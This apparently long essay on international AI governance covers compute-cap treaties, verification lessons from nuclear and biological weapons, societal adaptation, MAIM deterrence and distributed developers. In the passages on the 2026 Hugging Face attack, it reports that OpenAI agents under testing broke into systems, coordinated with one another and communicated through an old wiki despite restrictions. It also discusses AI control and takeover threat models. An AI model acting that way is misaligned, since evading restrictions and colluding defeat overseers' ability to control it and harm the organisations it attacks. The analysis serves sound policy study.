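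Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or more, and that a chip delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's maximum. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run that reaches the limit in that time needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 29,000 chips.

These chips cost about $900 million at the price given by Scher and colleagues. If each chip and its share of the cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, together they would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

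Now suppose that algorithms become six times more efficient in a year. About 4,800 chips can then produce an equally capable model in a run of only 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This run is legal, although the model is as dangerous as the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

Sixfold is at the high end of the usual estimates. Scher and colleagues use a figure of three times a year, as do Genewein and colleagues. It comes from work by Ho and colleagues in 2024, who estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. The number of chips needed for the same model falls very differently across this range:

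| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 29,000 | 16,000 | 8,900 | 5,000 |
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 | 130 |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make a limit obsolete before diplomats could meet to revise it.

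If states keep lowering the limit, as Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, states can probably detect a secret training run on 29,000 chips today. In two years they could be searching for 3,200 chips, or even 800. A limit on training is therefore much easier to verify if an agreement also slows the improvement of algorithms, which means restricting research.

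### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, have written a full text for such an agreement. It follows a shorter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's draft would stop the development of superintelligence until people can do it safely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead, but the aim is for every country to join. Scher and colleagues expect developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years if only these two countries stopped.

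The draft has four levels of control over training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | no approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors both have to approve it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that already existed | banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, three times what the draft allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms. Officials could make exceptions for uses they considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

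Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would list the location, type and, where available, serial number of every chip in such groups. It would update the list at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks in advance. Broken chips would stay on the list until officials certified their destruction. Inspectors would watch the factories so that each new chip was recorded before anyone could use it.

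The limits on chips make the limits on training harder to break. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A small company could therefore train a modest model on its own machines, but using them to break the ban would be impractical.

Inspectors inside the data centres could use cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work, and would have to shut down any chips they couldn't adequately check. The draft also bans research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to train a model across many small sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

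A council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and other countries could join later. Both members would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto the technical staff. The staff could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's support. Countries that stayed outside couldn't buy AI chips from members. If someone still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

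### Objections to the draft

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They propose starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement. They also discuss ways the agreement could fail or do harm, some of them serious.

The most immediate is *breakout*, in which a country openly leaves the agreement and starts training. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI. But a lawful data centre with 100,000 chips could complete the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run of the earlier example in

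29,000 ÷ 100,000 × 100 days = 29 days.

Other countries would know that the inspectors had gone, but sanctions rarely change a government's mind within a month, so those countries would have to disable the data centre or start racing themselves. If the data centre belonged to the United States or China, an attack on it could lead to nuclear war. Scher and colleagues note that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and chip factories were gone, but they don't think the longer warning is clearly worth giving up today's AI.

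The council's rules cause a related problem. The draft has the council approve *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors visit a place they suspect of hiding something. Taken by itself, the requirement that both members agree would let either of them block an inspection of its own territory. The two countries would still have their spies, and a refusal would look suspicious, but suspicion is easier to dismiss than evidence from an inspection, such as a photograph of 5,000 undeclared chips.

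The ban on research is probably the hardest part to verify. An unauthorised training run needs a building full of chips, but a new algorithm may need only a few people and a small experiment. The draft's limits would let them run week-long experiments on 16 H100s without telling anyone. Without an effective ban, better algorithms would make the chip limit ineffective. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after about seven years 16 chips could do the work that 29,000 did at the start. At sixfold a year, it would take about four years. The ban also conflicts with academic freedom and perhaps with the American constitution. The US government has long claimed the power to keep nuclear ideas secret even if a private person thinks of them, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

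Another weakness has grown since 2025. An inspector can tell from slow cables that a data centre isn't training a large model, but not whether the AI it runs is being used to invent better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because it wasn't obvious that the AI systems of August 2025 could do much by themselves to speed up the development of superintelligence. They warned that once such systems existed, states would also have to control what people did with them, which would require more invasive inspections. Genewein and colleagues now report that the automation of AI research has begun.

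Critics could also object that the agreement would enable tyranny, because governments would gather AI chips into a few places and monitor scientists' careers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That reply is reasonable to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is decades away would see a large increase in state power now to guard against a distant danger.

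Finally, a halt that began for good reasons might never end. The draft suggests conditions for ending it, such as years of success in solving alignment problems, but leaves the details to world leaders. Both council members must agree to change the limits, so either one could keep the halt going as long as that member stayed in the agreement.

### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

The most developed model for verification is the system of *safeguards* run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone missing. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors over 700 facilities, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the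 agency's tools could help govern AI.

Safeguards have worked fairly well. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 have nuclear power, according to Shavit. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Safeguards failed differently in Iraq, where inspectors mostly checked what the government declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger type of agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material as well. An AI agreement would need this power from the start, because a chip register can also miss what states don't declare.

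The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can cheat on a treaty that has no inspections. It banned germ weapons from 1975 but created no inspectorate. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had helped write the convention, but it secretly expanded its germ weapons programme as the treaty took effect. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat.

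Western governments were suspicious but couldn't prove it. They learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme. If each of them had even a 1% chance of revealing it, we would expect the secret to have come out much sooner. This is a strong reason not to rely on whistleblowers alone, at least in a dictatorship that can punish them and their families.

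It is unclear whether inspections would have exposed violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy a small stock quickly. Countries negotiated a system of inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. Governments may well raise the same objections to inspecting AI companies.

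Large training runs are more like enriching uranium, because they need rare equipment, a lot of power and a big building, while research on algorithms is more like biology. As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, which makes AI harder to inspect. An agreement that states could verify as well as nuclear safeguards when they signed it might therefore be as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention ten years later.

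Good verification also can't save an agreement that governments no longer want. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, signed in 1991. Its successor, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) attributes this largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. Inspections can show each side that the other is complying, but they can't stop a third country from changing what weapons each side thinks it needs.

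### Rules that leave nothing to count

Some proposed limits concern how armed forces use AI. In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-assisted cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that Jiang wants both countries to promise that AI will never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes a military hotline and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

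These rules are more modest than MIRI's draft but far harder to verify. A few lines of software in a secret military system determine whether a human approves a cyberattack, and no military will let foreign inspectors read them. Even after an attack, the victim might not be able to tell whether a person ordered it. The current US-China arrangements include no verification, and War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

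Sisson and Jiang's rules could still work if each government would keep them anyway, as with the presidents' rule on major military operations. A limit on training is not that kind of rule, because a government that kept to it while its rival cheated could lose the race.

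## Can the world do without central control or intensive monitoring?

Central control would give a few people enormous power, and intensive monitoring would intrude on almost everybody's private life. Some researchers think the world can manage without either by making societies harder to damage, letting states deter one another with threats of sabotage, or relying on competition among many AI developers to keep any one from dominating.

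### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Better AI methods have little effect until people turn them into products and reorganise their work around them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

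Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in tests, but its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases.

Slow adoption would give schools, courts and employers time to adjust, but it doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), and their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

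They oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. They think it can delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most, because the techniques are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. To gain more time, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. Nonproliferation would also leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws, like the shared flaws that once let worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

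The contrast with uranium is overstated, since training a leading model still takes thousands of chips from very few suppliers. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so an ability probably does spread quickly once somebody publishes a model that has it.

Even a few months before an AI ability becomes widely available can be valuable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time between an ability's first demonstration and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. She thinks using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread.

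Anthropic's Mythos model gave the world such a buffer. According to the post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), published a year after the book of the same name, the company had discovered by March 2026 that the model could hack as well as a state can. In April it announced Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies often have nobody who could act on the warning.

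### Preparing society

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect from a given AI ability that has spread to a given extent. They divide the measures into avoidance, which makes harmful use less likely, defence, which stops a harmful use from doing damage, and remedy, which limits the damage afterwards. The examples in this table are illustrations:

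| | Cyberattack on a power grid | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | AI companies close hackers' accounts | DNA companies screen orders |
| Defence | engineers repair the control software | masks and clean indoor air stop infections |
| Remedy | operators can restart the grid from nothing | doctors treat the sick and vaccinate everyone else |

None of these measures has to be very reliable by itself. Suppose that avoidance stops 80% of attacks, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedy undoes 80% of the damage from those that succeed. The share of the harm that remains is

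0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.8%.

Three mediocre measures combined would then do slightly better than one that works 99% of the time. That would be excellent protection against attacks on hospital computers, but not against 8,000 attempts to release a disease that could kill billions. On average, 320 of those attempts would get past avoidance and defence, and nobody could undo the deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame the way the American government works for the limited progress on resilience so far. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, while resilience needs laws, money and cooperation from many agencies. Their explanation is plausible, but it weakens their proposal, because if governments are too slow to prepare thousands of hospitals, a few months of nonproliferation may be the only protection those hospitals get.

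Some measures would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that make companies report accidents. Others, such as promoting competition and open-weight models, could backfire. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that these would make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommends them cautiously, with a readiness to change course. But changing course may be impossible once a model's weights are public.

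### Building defences first

*Differential technological development* means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order matters. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before the disease than ten years after it. He would discourage work on biological weapons and encourage work on detecting outbreaks.

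Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, defended a similar idea in 2023 under the name *d/acc*, where the *d* stands for "defensive", among other things. He favours technologies, such as secure software and systems that clean indoor air, that protect people without putting a central authority in charge.

Nielsen objects that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protection profitable. Protection is partly a public good, so companies supply too little of it. One of his suggestions is an AI danger tax. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $10 billion. At a chance of one in 100,000, it would be only $100 million. A tax is therefore easier to set for harms that people can already measure, such as fraud, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

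Slowing a technology can also restrict the wrong people. Bostrom wants to discourage cheaper uranium enrichment, but *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that an international ban would stop companies like General Electric, which want cheaper reactor fuel, while North Korea would ignore it. Speeding up protection avoids this problem and doesn't require anyone to recognise a dangerous idea in advance and suppress it.

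Even when done well, differential development may only delay the danger. Bostrom says this can happen when a defence is much harder to invent than the weapon, or when attackers keep their advantage even after both sides have invented everything they can. The delay is still worthwhile in these cases, but people will need other protection when it ends.

Defenders can plausibly beat attackers in software. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that for years programs have been finding flaws faster than people can. Anyone can download these programs, yet they became mainly tools of defence, partly because software makers have better access to their own software than outsiders do.

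Suppose a new AI model can find 500 flaws in a program that hospitals use. The program's maker gets the model first and repairs 98% of the flaws, leaving 10. But if a fifth of the hospitals haven't installed the repairs, they still have all 500 flaws, and attackers can use the published repairs to find them. The maker can therefore repair its program quickly while thousands of its customers remain vulnerable.

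Bostrom suggests that adequate protection against nuclear explosions may be impossible, which would leave a world with "easy nukes" permanently vulnerable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* proposes explosion-resistant buildings, or living farther apart so that each bomb kills fewer people. These measures would require rebuilding or abandoning the world's cities.

### The forecasts and the events of 2026

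*AI as Normal Technology* expected the risks to come mainly from how people use AI after its release, and judged that finding flaws automatically tends to help defenders. But the attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly warns that controls on releases may miss some of the most serious dangers, because companies also use models internally.

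In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised their view. They now think they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also think they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, which might give attackers the advantage. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest more in *AI control*, meaning methods for limiting what an agent can do even if it misbehaves. They believe methods that already existed would have prevented the attack.

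Despite these large concessions, they think their prediction of gradual change held up, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same attack. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would, the main differences being that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, and that an out-of-control group of AIs might try to overthrow a government as early as next year.

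One small disaster is consistent with both views. If AI improves gradually, people should get several more such warnings, each only a little worse than the last. If AI research speeds up as much as Christiano expects, the next disaster may be far worse. Narayanan (2026) puts the same condition on his framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave in July. He says it applies "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example because AI improves itself. The framework is therefore a reasonable guide to AI that falls short of superintelligence, but a poor reason for ignoring superintelligence.

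The case for resilience doesn't require AI to be a normal technology, though. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, but that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence that AI can help with defence. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had called for AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual. Hugging Face already had something similar. According to *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* (2026), a language model that sorted security alerts helped the company find the break-in. Other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. These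 tools were useful, but the attackers were already inside when the company found them, and a company can recover from a break-in more easily than a city can recover from a bomb.

### Deterrence by sabotage

None of these defences would stop a government that wanted to dominate the world with AI. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta, proposed that rivals could deter such a government by threatening to sabotage its project, with anything from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this deterrence *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that the leading powers are already in this position because AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

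The threat works only if a rival detects the project in time, and satellites can't show what a data centre is computing. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express about limiting AI's pace rather than about MAIM, compares this problem to detecting nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. The article says a data centre training its own successor looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, similarly objects that progress towards superintelligence is hard to observe. MAIM's defenders reply that states also have spies and hackers, and that AI companies keep their secrets badly.

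The rival also needs a recognisable red line. An obvious candidate is AI that does AI research with little human help, but such automation develops gradually. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have argued that this threshold is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, as it did in the Cold War. It can if ambiguity makes a government stop early, but ambiguity could equally encourage a government to take one small step after another, none of which seems worth a war.

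The rival must also be able to do lasting damage. Bombs can destroy chips, but the project's owner may have copies of the model elsewhere. A cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. The threat of attack gives every government a reason to bury or scatter its data centres, which makes the projects harder to see and to hit.

Finally, both sides have to keep the conflict limited. Under mutual assured destruction, a government threatens to strike back after an attack. MAIM requires it to strike first, in peacetime, on the basis of what its spies believe about a computer program. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, were among those who criticised the nuclear analogy. Suppose the two sides together have a 2% chance each year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attacking it. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such attack is

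1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 18%.

MAIM could work without being very reliable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 0.6 to a government and mutual restraint 0.5. If sabotage would leave the racer with nothing, a chance of success above 17% is enough to deter racing. A government that gave no weight to catastrophe would value racing alone at 0.8, and deterring it would take a chance of about 38%. If each of the four conditions has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, sabotage succeeds with probability 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 24%. At 80% each, the figure is 41%. However, neither government can measure the probabilities that would determine whether the threat deters racing.

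The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that MAIM already describes how the great powers behave. In September, Amodei wrote that AI was now building the next generation of AI. Bessent said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter". If the red line is a hostile rival having self-improving AI, Beijing had public grounds to think the United States was approaching it. Beijing responded with talks, and no state is publicly known to have sabotaged another's AI project to stop a bid for dominance. Sabotage could be secret, and the line could still be far off. But a threat can deter only if the other side knows about it, so a threat that no state makes openly is weak.

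One advantage of MAIM over a treaty is that it doesn't require trust. It might also make inspections more attractive, because a government that feared an attack would want to prove that its project was harmless. But it wouldn't stop a race in which both sides stay level and cut corners, and it can't deter an individual who is willing to die. To deal with such people, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add nonproliferation, which aims to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that policy.

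### Many developers who check one another

Another proposal is to spread control of AI among many organisations. *AI as Normal Technology* favours competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one. If ten developers are equally strong and one tries to seize power, or loses control of its AI, the other nine together have nine times its resources. This could protect well against tyranny without requiring a world authority or cameras in people's homes.

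Doing without central control or intensive monitoring depends on developers staying roughly level. Thompson, a journalist who thinks AI is far from normal, describes the worry that the first country with self-improving AI might gain a durable advantage. Nine trailing developers may then be unable to restrain the leader. The AIs would also have to oppose one another when it mattered. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that agents used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions. All of these agents came from one company, so they are weak evidence of how AIs from rival companies would behave, but they do show that having many AIs doesn't guarantee many independent checks. More encouragingly, a different company noticed the attack.

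A balance of power also can't contain a weapon that one person can use alone. Nine powerful companies can outspend a tenth, but they can't retaliate against somebody who has already released a disease and expects to die of it. Having more developers also gives an attacker more places to look for help. If each has an independent 5% chance of leaving a dangerous ability unguarded, the chance that at least one does rises from about 10% with two developers to 40% with ten. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* would answer that more inventors also find more antidotes. For flaws in software, having ten companies looking for repairs may well be worth the extra danger. For a weapon like "easy nukes", there may be no defence for the ten to find, and an attacker would need only one of them to make a mistake.
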